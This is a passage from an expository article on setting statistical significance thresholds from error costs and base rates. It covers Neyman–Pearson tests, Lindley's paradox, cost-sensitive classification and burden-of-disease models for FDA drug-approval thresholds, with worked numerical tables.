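| Patients per arm | d | Miss rate at α = 0.025 | Implied k | α if k stays at 4.7 | Miss rate if k stays at 4.7 |
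|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.83 | 19.3% | 4.7 | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| 200 | 5 | 0.12% | 1/15 | 0.25% | 1.4% |
| 288 | 6 | 0.003% | 1/500 | 0.06% | 0.3% |

If half of such drugs work, an analyst who keeps α at 0.025 with 64 patients per arm treats a false alarm as almost five times as bad as a miss. With 288 patients per arm, the same α treats a miss as about 500 times as bad as a false alarm, even though the drug and the disease are the same. The analyst would then approve the drug on an observed difference of 1.31 points, a result about 500 times as probable if the drug does nothing as if its true effect is 4 points. As the sample grows, k first rises to a peak of 6.8 at about 31 patients per arm, then falls, dropping below 1 at about 123.

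Pericchi and Pereira (2013), in *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels*, give an example of how this can happen. A statistician plans a study to test a null mean of −1 against an alternative of 1, when single measurements have a standard deviation of 3. Twenty measurements give α = 0.05 and β = 0.091. The researchers then return with 100 measurements, because these cost no more than 20. If α stays at 0.05, β drops to about 1 in 4 million, and the test rejects the null whenever the sample average is above −0.51. An average of −0.5 therefore counts as evidence for a mean of 1, although it is three times as far from 1 as from −1 and about 67,000 times as probable under the null as under the alternative.

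Pericchi and Pereira argue that the statistician already has the information needed to fix this. The original plan implied a k of about 1.6, and applying the same k to 100 measurements gives an α of 0.00033 and a miss rate of 0.00055. Deliberately choosing α and β when planning a study is a way of specifying the costs of errors, so the common complaint that nobody can specify them doesn't apply to studies planned this way.

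A larger trial need not have a lower k if its planners enlarged it to detect a smaller effect. A trial with 256 patients per arm that aims to detect a benefit of 2 points and one with 64 per arm that aims to detect 4 points both have a separation of 2.83, so they have the same k. By Grieve's formula, all trials planned with the same α and the same power share a threshold, whatever their size. Pericchi and Pereira accordingly accept that significance tests work for carefully designed studies. Problems arise when something other than the target effect determines the sample size, as when data are easy to collect, patients drop out or someone merges several studies.

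### A coin toss between two tests

An analyst who lets k vary from one study to another can make more errors than necessary with the same data. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a laboratory runs a weak test, with a separation of 2, or a strong test, with a separation of 5, on a sample. The laboratory knows which test it has run. It can use α = 0.05 for both tests, or a single threshold k for both.

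| Rule | Weak test: α, β | Strong test: α, β | Average α | Average β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 in both | 5%, 36.1% | 5%, 0.04% | 5% | 18.1% |
| k = 1.85 in both | 9.6%, 24.4% | 0.4%, 0.9% | 5% | 12.6% |
| k = 2 in both | 8.9%, 25.7% | 0.4%, 0.9% | 4.7% | 13.3% |

With k at 1.85, the laboratory has the same average false-alarm rate as under the 5% rule and 30% fewer misses. With k at 2, it has fewer errors of both kinds. The 5% rule does badly because it implies a k of 3.6 for the weak test and 1/72 for the strong one. Moving one percentage point of false alarms from the strong test to the weak one loses almost no power on the strong test and gains 3.6 points on the weak one. Such exchanges keep reducing misses until the two slopes are equal.

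The lemma gives the same answer if the laboratory treats the coin toss as part of the data. The coin has the same probabilities under both hypotheses, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. The most powerful test of the whole experiment therefore uses the same k for both tests. Using α = 0.05 in each test maximizes power within each test, but not over the whole experiment.

*Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958) introduced a more extreme version. A random device chooses one of two sources for a single measurement, in effect a crude instrument with a large standard deviation or a precise one with a much smaller one. The alternative lies about one of the crude instrument's standard deviations above the null. Testing each instrument at 5% puts its cutoff 1.64 of its own standard deviations above the null. The most powerful test with an overall false-positive rate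 of 5% moves the cutoffs to about 1.28 for the crude instrument and 5 for the precise one. This raises power on the crude instrument from about 26% to 39%, and the precise one still almost never gives a wrong result.

Cox nevertheless preferred to test each instrument at 5% when the purpose is to learn from the data at hand. A scientist who knows that a measurement came from the crude instrument should not relax the standard for it because the random choice might have picked the precise one. This is a strong objection to setting α by averaging over instruments that nobody used. It does not apply to choosing k from the costs and base rate, since that k would be the same if the other instrument did not exist. Cox noted that methods based only on observed likelihood ratios avoid the difficulty, because the ratio is the same whether or not the analyst takes the random choice into account.

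Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing*, turn the coin example's lesson into an argument about betting. In a "Dutch book", a person accepts several bets that each look fair but together lose money whatever happens. Schervish and colleagues treat a preference for one test over another as a willingness to swap the second test's expected losses for the first's. Someone who insists on 5% would give up the weak test at k = 2 for the weak test at 5%. That swap lowers false alarms by 3.9 points if the null is true and raises misses by 10.5 points if the alternative is true. The corresponding swap on the strong test raises false alarms by 4.6 points under the null and lowers misses by 0.9 points under the alternative. Together, the two swaps add 0.7 points of false alarms if the null is true and 9.6 points of misses if the alternative is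 true, so the person loses either way. They also measure how fast such losses accumulate, to separate slightly incoherent procedures from grossly incoherent ones.

Malinsky (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing, "Dutch Book" Arguments, and Risk*, doubts that this should persuade a scientist who does not bet. The general theorem multiplies each swap by a number, which can be read as the size of a bet but has no clear meaning in a laboratory. Malinsky instead adds up the error rates of tests at two sample sizes. Some pair of alternative tests has a lower total than two tests at 5%, whichever hypothesis is true, as in the table's last row. This version needs no bets, coins or prior probabilities. It only extends the classical principle that a test with lower risk in every case is better from single tests to combinations of tests.

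Malinsky's sum assumes that the null is true in both tests or in neither. If the tests concern unrelated hypotheses, the null might be true in the weak test and false in the strong one, and then the 5% rule makes fewer errors than the common threshold. Over many studies the common threshold again does better, provided that weak and strong studies have the same costs and base rates. A laboratory that uses weak tests mainly for alternatives that are unlikely to be true has a good reason to set a higher k for them. But to justify 5% in both tests of the coin example, ω(1 − π)/π would have to be about 260 times as high for the weak test as for the strong one.

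The coin toss is also the reason costs enter as a weighted sum of α and β. Someone who is indifferent between two tests should be equally willing to let a coin toss choose between them, and the error rates of that procedure lie on the straight line joining those of the two tests. Grieve reports that Dennis Lindley and Leonard Savage showed that lines of indifference between α and β must be straight and parallel. Their common slope is the exchange rate. Someone who uses the same α at every sample size has a different exchange rate at each one.

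### Lindley's paradox

Lindley's paradox is a puzzle about large samples. Suppose the null is that a mean is exactly zero and the alternative is that it isn't. A result lies 1.96 standard errors from zero, so its two-sided p-value, the smallest α at which the test would reject the null, is 0.05. A Bayesian gives the null some prior probability and spreads the rest over the possible effects. Berger and Sellke (1987) describe how the Bayesian's probability for the null goes to 1 as the sample grows with the p-value and the prior held fixed, even though the conventional test at α = 0.05 rejects the null every time.

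Datta, Polson and colleagues (2026), in *A New Look at Bayesian Testing*, work through a case with 1,000 observations. They spread the alternative over effects of all sizes with a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, whose width is one standard deviation of the data. In large samples, a result t standard errors from zero is then about

√(1.57n) × exp(−t²/2)

times as probable under the null as under the alternative. For n = 1,000 and t = 1.96 this is 5.8. A Bayesian who began with even odds would now give the null a probability of 85%, on data that the conventional test counts as significant evidence against it. With 100,000 observations the same t favours the null by 58 to 1.

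This happens because the standard error shrinks as the sample grows. With 1,000 observations, 1.96 standard errors is an effect of only 0.06 standard deviations. Most effects the alternative allows are much larger and would have produced a much larger t, whereas a t near 2 is only mildly unusual under the null. If the two hypotheses were equally probable before the data, they remain so when t is 2.25 with 100 observations, 2.71 with 1,000 and 3.46 with 100,000. Jeffreys had published a similar table in 1935, in which the critical difference divided by the square root of the sample size rises from 2.26 for a sample of 40 to 4.57 for a sample of 100,000.

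Pericchi and Pereira argue that Lindley's paradox is a clash between fixing α and minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates, rather than between Bayesian and frequentist methods, as many statisticians read it. In their problem with means of −1 and 1, both rules are frequentist and neither uses a prior. The fixed-rate rule always puts the cutoff 1.645 standard errors above −1, so its false-alarm rate stays at 5% however much data arrive. The weighted rule keeps its cutoff close to the midpoint between the means. As the sample grows, that midpoint lies more and more standard errors from each mean, so both of the rule's error rates go to zero. The two rules therefore disagree about more and more results, as in Lindley's paradox. If one reads the weights as prior probabilities, the weighted rule is also the Bayesian rule of rejecting the null when its posterior probability falls below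 one half.

This diagnosis is correct for two simple hypotheses but less complete when the alternative covers many effects. To compute a single miss rate, Pericchi and Pereira have to average over those effects, and the weights in the average act as a prior. The weights also affect how fast the cutoff rises. Measured in standard errors, it grows roughly as √n against a single alternative, but only as √(log n) under Datta and colleagues' spread of effects. A frequentist can therefore avoid the paradox without assigning a probability to the null, but must still decide how much weight to give each possible effect.

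Others would keep the p-value and change how people read it. *P values overstate the evidence against the null* (Mayo, 2014) notes that I. J. Good recommended requiring smaller p-values in larger samples. Mayo, a philosopher, prefers to leave the p-value alone and bear in mind that a larger sample makes a test sensitive to smaller discrepancies. With 100,000 observations and a t of 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to about 0.012 standard deviations, so a reader who checks it won't infer a large effect. Checking the interval prevents that misreading, but someone who has to approve or reject a drug still needs a cutoff. Mayo and Aris Spanos have also proposed severity, a measure of how well a test has probed a hypothesis. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* (Glymour) shows that severity does not converge as data accumulate unless its threshold also changes with the sample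 size.

Rules that tighten α in large samples also imply error costs. Grieve discusses Peter Freeman's advice to require a p-value of 0.001 or less in samples above about 200. Freeman's figure came from a likelihood-ratio threshold of 4, so it suits someone who considers a false alarm four times as bad as a miss.

### What the theory requires

Neyman and Pearson's remark that even exact prior probabilities for the alternatives could not improve a uniformly most powerful test holds only if α is fixed. If the analyst may choose α, those probabilities matter. Suppose that half of all drugs work and that both errors have the same cost. If the drugs that work have an effect of 2 points, the best cutoff in the 64-patient trial is x = 0.71, with an α of 24%. If they have an effect of 6 points, the best cutoff is 2.12, with an α of 1.7%. Learning which kind of drug is more common, or learning the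 base rate, moves the cutoff, but the best test is still a one-tailed test on x. Neyman and Pearson are more careful in the summary at the end of their 1933 paper, where they claim only that no "more efficient" test is available and define efficiency as having the fewest misses for a fixed α.

A defender of Neyman and Pearson can reply that their theory never required one α for all sample sizes. They described a family of best regions, one for each α, and left the choice among them open. Malinsky calls the 0.05 level a convention that practitioners added to the theory, and Datta and colleagues call a fixed α the common way to implement the theory. The international guideline on statistics in drug trials, which Grieve quotes, also describes 5% as conventional and allows the choice to depend on how plausible the hypothesis is beforehand and what impact the results are meant to have.

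This reply successfully defends the lemma, because an analyst who holds k constant still uses a most powerful test at every sample size and avoids both the sure loss and Lindley's paradox. It also defends trials that share a planned α and power, because they already share a k. But it requires giving up the practice of applying 5% to whatever data turn up, and the analyst must then derive k from costs and base rates.

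Fixing α at a much lower level doesn't help either. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only when a result is five standard errors from the null, which corresponds to an α of about 3 in 10 million. Malinsky objects that journals apply this standard regardless of sample size. At that cutoff, k is about 270,000 for a separation of 5, 1 for a separation of 10, and 1/160,000 for a separation of 12.

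## Setting the threshold when costs and base rates are known

An analyst who knows the cost of each error and how often a signal is present can use those figures to set k and α, rather than starting from a conventional α and working out which costs it implies.

### Deciding one result at a time

Suppose again that a miss costs 1 unit and a false alarm costs ω units. The amount each possible result adds to the expected cost depends on what the analyst decides after seeing it.

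- Deciding "signal" adds ω(1 − π)p₀, the cost of a false alarm times the probability that there is no signal and this result occurs.
- Deciding "no signal" adds πp₁, the probability that there is a signal and this result occurs.

The total is lowest when every result gets the cheaper of the two decisions. So the analyst should decide "signal" whenever πp₁ is greater than ω(1 − π)p₀, or in other words whenever the likelihood ratio is above

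k = [(1 − π)/π] × ω.

At a tie the two decisions cost the same, so the analyst never needs to randomise.

This is another likelihood-ratio test. As Pavon points out, the cost ratio takes the place of the multiplier in Neyman and Pearson's calculation. They chose the multiplier last, to make the false-alarm rate equal α. Here the analyst knows the multiplier from the start, and it determines α. The lemma gives the family of tests worth considering, and the costs and base rate determine which one to use.

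The same rule can be stated using the posterior probability, which is the probability of a signal given the data. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds of a signal equal the prior odds, π/(1 − π), times the likelihood ratio. The analyst therefore decides "signal" when the posterior odds exceed ω, or equivalently when the posterior probability exceeds ω/(1 + ω). This cutoff is 75% if a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, and about 9% if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The base rate does not change this cutoff, but it does change how strong the evidence must be to reach it.

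### Four payoffs instead of two costs

So far correct decisions have cost nothing, but in practice they often have costs or benefits of their own. A hit may lead to expensive treatment, for instance. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a table with a cost for each of the four outcomes. The rule keeps its form, with

ω = (cost of a false alarm − cost of a correct rejection) / (cost of a miss − cost of a hit).

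The numerator is the extra loss from being wrong rather than right when there is no signal, and the denominator is the corresponding extra loss when there is a signal. Both should be positive. If a false alarm caused less loss than a correct rejection, while a miss caused more loss than a hit, the analyst should always decide "signal" and would need no data. Psychologists use this version to judge whether an observer's threshold suits the payoffs.

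Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card transaction of x dollars. Fraud is the signal, and refusing the transaction means deciding "signal".

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | gain $20 | lose $20 |
| Approve | lose x | gain 0.02x |

Refusing a legitimate transaction annoys a customer, and refusing a fraudulent one may prevent further fraud. A wrong decision on a transaction of x dollars costs the bank 20 + 0.02x dollars if the transaction is legitimate and 20 + x dollars if it is fraudulent. The ratio of the first loss to the second, ω, is 0.51 for a $20 purchase, so the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud is above 34%. For a $1,000 purchase, ω is 0.039 and the cutoff falls to 3.8%, so the bank should refuse many large transactions that are probably legitimate.

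The threshold moves here because the size of the transaction changes the two losses in different proportions. If a feature of the data multiplied both losses by the same factor, the factor would cancel and leave the threshold unchanged. Kelbert and Suhov (2024), in *Context-sensitive hypothesis-testing and exponential families*, weight both errors by a common function of the data, and the rule that minimises the sum of the weighted errors is the same one that minimises the unweighted sum.

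### The drug trial with costs

For two normal curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio equals k at the cutoff c = d/2 + (ln k)/d. The error rates are then

α = Φ(−(ln k)/d − d/2) and β = Φ((ln k)/d − d/2).

Grieve derived this solution after ecologists had proposed searching for the best α numerically. The cutoff is the midpoint between the curves, shifted by (ln k)/d. The next table applies the formulas to the restless-legs trial, with 64 patients per arm and a separation of 2.83. The last column divides the expected cost of the conventional α = 0.025 by the lowest achievable expected cost.

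| Cost ratio ω | Base rate π | k | Observed difference needed (points) | α | β | Relative cost of α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 3 | 2.55 | 0.036 | 0.153 | 1.03 |
| 1/10 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 0.85 | 0.274 | 0.013 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 1/100 | 297 | 4.85 | 0.0003 | 0.725 | 9.3 |
| 1/10 | 1/100 | 9.9 | 3.15 | 0.013 | 0.273 | 1.09 |

The top row is Grieve's example. Optimising reduces the cost by only 3% there, because the convention already implies a k of 4.7, which is not far from 3. The second row might describe a fatal disease with no other treatment, where missing a drug that works is ten times as bad as approving one that doesn't. The best test then approves more than a quarter of useless drugs, and the conventional test's cost is nearly five times as high.

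When only one drug in 100 works, k is 99 times as high as it is when half of them do. With a cost ratio of 3, the analyst should approve a drug only if the observed difference is at least 4.85 points, which is more than the benefit the trial was designed to detect. This test misses 73% of the drugs that work, and its expected cost is only 18% lower than that of approving nothing. The conventional test has more than seven times the expected cost of approving nothing, because false alarms outnumber the few real discoveries. With a cost ratio of 1/10, the rarity of working drugs roughly offsets the seriousness of missing one, and the conventional test is again close to the best choice.

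Costs and base rates matter most when the data are weak, because the shift (ln k)/d grows as the separation d shrinks. With 8 patients per arm, the separation is 1. At k = 297, the analyst would have to see a difference of about 25 points on a scale that only goes up to 40. The costs and base rates in effect determine the decision before the trial begins, so the trial is not worth running to make that decision.

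The formulas can also set the size of a trial. Grieve asks how many patients are needed to bring the weighted average (3α + β)/4, which counts false alarms three times as much as misses, down to 0.05. With 64 patients per arm, the lowest possible value is 0.065. Reaching 0.05 requires 78 per arm, with α = 0.028 and β = 0.113. Both error rates fall, whereas holding α fixed would use all the extra patients to reduce misses.

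### Why the exchange rate should be constant

*History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* traces the idea of minimising a weighted average of the two error rates to a 1953 article by Dennis Lindley, who was following Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory. Grieve credits Lindley and Leonard Savage with proposing it first, but in work published from 1961 onwards. In the 1953 article, Lindley found that the critical value must rise slowly with the sample size, as it does in Jeffreys's tests. Jeffreys commented that the two increases seem at first sight to have quite different origins. His own allowed for selection, since a striking result should be discounted if people have searched especially hard for one, while Lindley's allowed for the cost of installing new plant when the benefit would be small. But he added that one might have expected the two to be similar.

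A weighted sum is only one way of combining two error rates, so using it needs a defence. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) records the one Savage gave at a London seminar in 1959. He compared choosing between pairs of α and β to choosing between combinations of bread and wine. Economists describe such preferences with indifference curves, which join combinations that a person likes equally well. Savage and Lindley argued that the curves for error rates are parallel straight lines, which is what a weighted sum gives. Some statisticians had assumed that these curves could take almost any shape, as they can for bread and wine.

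The lines are straight because of the coin toss between equally good tests described earlier. A similar argument shows that they are parallel. Suppose an analyst is indifferent between a test with α = 0.02 and β = 0.30 and a test with α = 0.06 and β = 0.18. The analyst therefore accepts three more points of misses to remove one point of false alarms. Suppose also that a fair coin decides whether the analyst uses the chosen test or a third test with α = 0.10 and β = 0.50. The third test is the same whichever of the first two the analyst chose, so the analyst should still be indifferent. The two mixtures have error rates of (0.06, 0.40) and (0.08, 0.34), and the exchange rate between them is again three to one. Varying the third test and the odds of the coin shows that the same rate holds in other parts of the graph.

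The best test lies where the curve of achievable error rates has this slope. Since the slope equals the critical likelihood ratio k, Savage concluded that someone who is offered a larger experiment should keep k the same and let both error rates fall.

The argument is weakest in its premise that someone who is indifferent between two tests should not mind if a coin picks one. An analyst who cares only about the larger of the two error rates is indifferent between (0.02, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.02), but would prefer a coin toss between them because it gives (0.16, 0.16). Savage thought it quite unreasonable to choose between two simple hypotheses in this way. An analyst who knows the base rate has a further reason to accept the straight lines, since expected cost is a weighted sum of α and β.

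Egon Pearson, who took part in the seminar, objected that the slope is hard to specify in practice. Savage answered that any choice of test commits the analyst to some slope, and that the analyst often needs to specify it only to within a factor of 5, 10 or even 100. The precision required depends on the data. In the restless-legs trial, raising k from 1 to 10 changes the decision for 7% of useless drugs and 20% of drugs with a 4-point benefit. With 288 patients per arm, it changes the decision for only 0.1% and 0.3% of them, respectively.

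For Savage, the argument also led to Bayesian statistics. A consistent set of exchange rates, together with definite costs, determines a set of prior probabilities. The costs are needed because each exchange rate combines the base rate with the cost ratio. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) wrote that careful study of which tests are undominated leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities.

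Jerome Cornfield, a biostatistician at the US National Institutes of Health, took up the idea through his letters with Savage. *On becoming a Bayesian* (Greenhouse, 2012) reproduces part of the correspondence. In January 1962 Cornfield asked whether a given likelihood ratio means the same thing in every problem. Savage replied that it always multiplies the odds by the same factor, but that the ratio needed for a decision depends on the losses and the prior probabilities.

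Savage illustrated the point with three experiments. A woman who claims she can tell how a cup of tea was made is right about ten pairs of cups. A professor of eighteenth-century music correctly tells Mozart from Haydn on ten pairs of pages. A drunk on a train correctly calls ten secret coin tosses. Guessing would produce each result once in 1,024 attempts, so all three are equally significant. But Savage would remain sceptical but open-minded about the tea, have no practical doubt about the professor, and attribute the drunk's success to luck.

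Base rates can explain these reactions. Suppose the alternative hypothesis in each case is that the person never errs, which makes the likelihood ratio 1,024. A prior probability of 1 in 1,000 for the tea then gives a posterior probability of about 51%, a prior of 9 in 10 for the professor gives about 99.99%, and a prior of 1 in a million for the drunk gives about 0.1%.

In 1966 Cornfield proposed minimising a weighted sum of α and β, with weights that reflect the costs, and showed that the same principle applies to trials in which analysts examine the data as they arrive. Morris DeGroot presented the idea in a 1975 textbook and described it as more reasonable than fixing α and minimising β. Drug developers made little use of it for decades. The numerical searches that prompted Grieve's solution appeared in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*,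 by the ecologists Mudge and colleagues (2012).

### Hypotheses that cover many effects

DeGroot's theorem covers two simple hypotheses. Pericchi and Pereira extend it to composite hypotheses by averaging the error rates. The analyst assigns a weight to each possible effect within its hypothesis. α is then the weighted average false-alarm rate over the effects in the null, and β is the weighted average miss rate over the effects in the alternative.

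As with a fixed α, averaging reduces the problem to a choice between two simple hypotheses, with averaged likelihoods m₀ for the null and m₁ for the alternative. The analyst decides "signal" when the ratio m₁/m₀, a Bayes factor, is above k. The threshold k is still [(1 − π)/π] × ω, where π is now the total prior probability of all the effects in the alternative.

The best α can depend heavily on what the hypotheses include. Grieve works through a composite version of the restless-legs trial, in which the null is that the drug has no benefit or does harm, and the alternative is that it has some benefit. The prior for the true effect is normal, with a mean benefit of 4 points and a standard deviation of 8, so the null has a prior probability of 31%. With the same cost ratio of 3 as in the simple version, the best α rises from 0.036 to 0.275.

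The false-alarm rate of 27.5% applies only to a drug whose effect is exactly zero. Under Grieve's prior, almost all drugs without a benefit do harm, and many do a lot of harm. The best rule approves a drug if the observed difference is above 0.84 points. It has a 2% chance of approving a drug that makes patients 2 points worse, and about a 3 in 10,000 chance of approving one that makes them 4 points worse. Averaged over all the drugs without a benefit, the false-alarm rate is about 3%, and the average miss rate is about 7%. Using α = 0.025 instead would raise the expected cost by about two-thirds.

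The rule is equivalent to approving the drug if the posterior probability that it has no benefit is below 25%. Grieve also gives a version in which α is the limit on this probability instead of a false-alarm rate, and the best α is then 0.25. Both versions give the same cutoff on the observed difference.

The figure of 0.275 depends on a prior in which no noticeable share of drugs has an effect of exactly zero, so it is not a recommendation for drug trials in general. The next table keeps the cost ratio at 3 and varies the analyst's beliefs about the drugs. In the middle row, the possible benefits follow the positive part of Grieve's prior.

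| Belief about the drugs | Observed difference needed (points) | False-alarm rate at zero effect |
|---|---|---|
| Half do nothing, half have a benefit of 4 points | 2.55 | 3.6% |
| Half do nothing, half have a benefit of uncertain size | 3.16 | 1.3% |
| Effects spread around 4 points, 31% without benefit | 0.84 | 27.5% |

The middle row has the strictest cutoff because its alternative includes many large benefits, which would usually produce a large observed difference. A result of 2.55 points is therefore weaker evidence for that alternative than for a benefit of exactly 4 points. In the bottom row, even a small positive result makes serious harm unlikely, and the analyst has no particular reason to suspect an effect of zero.

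All three calculations treat all false alarms as equally bad, and all misses as equally bad. This is hard to defend for a continuous range of effects, since approving a slightly harmful drug is not as bad as approving a very harmful one. Pericchi and Pereira suggest combining the weights with the losses. For example, an analyst could define a range of benefits too small to matter and assign no loss to missing them.

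### Mistakes in applying the formula

It is easy to weight the errors by their costs and forget the base rate. Mudge and colleagues assume equal prior probabilities when there is no reliable information about them, but say that analysts should weight the errors by the prior probabilities when these are known. If one drug in 100 works and the cost ratio is 3, an analyst who ignores the base rate sets k at 3 instead of 297 and incurs 13 times the lowest possible expected cost.

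People who build classifiers can make the same mistake without noticing, because they often train them on equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Suppose such a classifier gives a case a 90% probability of being positive. If only one in 100 cases is positive where the classifier will be used, the correct probability is 8.3%. Elkan's general correction amounts to dividing the classifier's odds by the training odds and multiplying by the real odds. It assumes that positive cases look the same in both settings, and that negative cases do too.

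Elkan recommends training on the data as given and then applying the cost-based cutoff to the estimated probabilities. Some methods rank cases well but produce probabilities that are too extreme, and for these Elkan suggests finding the equivalent cutoff by experiment. The scikit-learn library has a tool for tuning a classifier's threshold, and its documentation demonstrates it on a cost problem from Elkan's paper.

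It is also easy to count a cost twice. Elkan criticises the cost table published with a well-known set of German credit data, in which refusing a good customer costs 1, lending to a bad one costs 5, and correct decisions cost nothing. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant is, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The table includes the lost profit of 1 as a cost but omits the same profit when the bank earns it, so totals calculated from it are wrong. The threshold is still right, because a mistake loses the bank 1 on a good customer and 5 on a bad one, which means it should refuse when the probability of default is above 17%. But if someone added the profit on good loans to the table without removing the cost of refusing good customers, the loss from refusing them would double to 2. The cutoff would rise to 29%, and the bank would make too many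 bad loans.

An analyst can also count base rates twice. *A decision-theoretic approach to Bayesian clinical trial design and evaluation of robustness* shows that an analyst can validly absorb the prior probabilities into the costs and compare the Bayes factor with the adjusted cost ratio. Multiplying that adjusted ratio by (1 − π)/π would apply the base rates a second time. Grieve allows ω to stand for either relative costs or relative prior probabilities, but here it covers costs alone.

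Conditional and overall error rates are also easy to confuse. An α of 0.025 means that 2.5% of useless drugs pass, not that 2.5% of approved drugs are useless. If one drug in 100 works, 2.5% of all conventional trials lead to approval of a useless drug and 0.8% to approval of a working one, so about three-quarters of approved drugs are useless. An overall rate can also be mistaken for a conditional one. In Grieve's composite example, the "average" type I error rate at α = 0.025 is 0.00057, or 0.057%. This is the probability that a drug has no benefit and passes, so it already includes the 31% prior probability of no benefit. Among drugs without a benefit, the rate is 0.18%.

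The costs that a threshold implies depend on the base rate and the slope k of the ROC curve there, not on the ratio of the two error rates. *Reinterpretation of the results of randomized clinical trials* infers from the common choice of α = 0.05 and β = 0.2 that researchers consider a false alarm four times as serious as a miss. But for a one-sided test with those error rates, k is 2.7, not 4. With the same power and an α of 0.005, the ratio of the error rates is 40 but k is only 19.

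## Putting figures on the costs in trials and field studies

The threshold formula requires a base rate and a cost ratio. Researchers have supplied them for drug approval and environmental monitoring, and the resulting values of α range from a few in 100,000 to more than 30%. Much of that range comes from assumptions about sample size and effect size, and less from the costs.

### Weights from the burden of disease

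Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate the α that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should require for drugs against different diseases. They count costs in lost health instead of money. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the model in a working paper with the same title.

Let N be the number of people with the disease and n the number of patients in each arm of the trial. Let h be the harm to a patient who takes a useless drug with side effects, and s the harm to a patient who goes without a drug that works.

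| | Cost of a wrong decision | Cost of running the trial |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is useless | Nh | nh |
| The drug works | Ns | γnNs |

A trial of a useless drug harms the n patients who take it. A trial of a drug that works delays treatment for everyone with the disease, and each extra patient per arm adds to the delay. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ at 0.00004, so the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients per arm costs 4% as much as rejecting the drug altogether. If half of such drugs work, the expected cost is

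½ × (Nhα + Nsβ + nh + γnNs).

For a given n, the choice of α affects only the first two terms, so the best threshold k is h/s. The last two terms keep the trial from growing without limit.

The weights come from a study of the burden of disease in the United States in 2010. For each disease,

s = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease).

Years lived with disability weight each person with a condition by its severity, from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death. Mild anaemia scores 0.005, and the terminal phase of cancer without medication scores 0.519. The same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment gives h = 0.07, which Montazerhodjat and Lo use for every drug. They also assume that an effective drug improves the outcome by one-eighth of a standard deviation. Here are their results for eight of the 25 diseases.

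| Disease | People affected (thousands) | Severity s | Best n per arm | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23 | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78 | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 290 | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5,145 | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 8,896 | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 23,695 | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
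| Prostate cancer | 3,710 | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 9,919 | 0.04 | 2,447 | 1.1% |

For 20 of the 25 diseases the best α is above the usual 2.5%. The 2019 version adds a limit on the trial's power and puts the best α at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Isakov and colleagues conclude that 2.5% is far too strict for terminal illnesses with no treatments and somewhat too lax for less deadly ones.

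The second half of that conclusion depends on the size of the trial. For prostate cancer, h/s is only about 1.4, so the two errors are almost equally bad. The best α is low because a trial with 2,414 patients per arm can keep both error rates below 2%. A more typical trial, with 90% power at an α of 2.5%, would need 1,345 patients per arm under the same assumptions. In a trial of that size, the same weights give a best α of 4.2%, so 2.5% would be too strict for prostate cancer as well.

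### Assumptions behind the 27.9%

For pancreatic cancer, k is about 1/10. With even prior odds, the rule amounts to approving any drug with more than about a 9% chance of working. Whether that is reasonable depends on several inputs, and the next table shows the best design when each is changed separately.

| Assumption for pancreatic cancer | Best n per arm | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,027 | 27.9% |
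| 60% of drugs work | 690 | 51.2% |
| 30% of drugs work | 1,420 | 11% |
| 10% of drugs work | 1,670 | 3.9% |
| Delay costs half as much | 1,550 | 14% |
| A working drug has twice the effect | 560 | 6.3% |
| A working drug relieves a tenth of the burden | 1,670 | 3.6% |

Montazerhodjat and Lo report the 51.2% figure to argue for using better information than a 50/50 prior. Most of the rise in α comes from the smaller trial size that is optimal under the new prior. If n stayed at 1,027, α would rise only to about 33%.

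The last row concerns the weakest assumption. Montazerhodjat and Lo set the cost of a miss at the full severity of the disease, which in effect treats every working drug as a cure. A drug that shifts the outcome by an eighth of a standard deviation is unlikely to be one. They also exaggerate in the other direction by assuming that every useless drug has side effects, which they describe as a worst case.

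The best α is still above 2.5% in every row, so the convention remains too strict for pancreatic cancer under any one of these changes. Some combinations of changes reverse this finding. For example, the best α is 1.4% if one drug in ten works and a working drug relieves a tenth of the burden.

The gain from abandoning the convention varies just as widely. Under the published assumptions, the usual design, with 1,345 patients per arm, has an expected cost 1.9 times the lowest achievable. If a working drug relieves a tenth of the burden, the ratio is only 1.14.

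### Choosing the sample size and the threshold together

An analyst who has not yet collected the data can choose n as well as k. Grieve does this without putting a price on patients. For a given cost ratio ω, the lowest achievable weighted average of the error rates, (ωα + β)/(ω + 1), depends only on the separation d. The analyst picks a target for that average, finds the d that reaches it, and converts d into a sample size with

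n = 2 × (standard deviation × d / difference to detect)².

In the restless-legs trial with ω = 3, a target of 0.05 requires d² = 9.65, and so 78 patients per arm.

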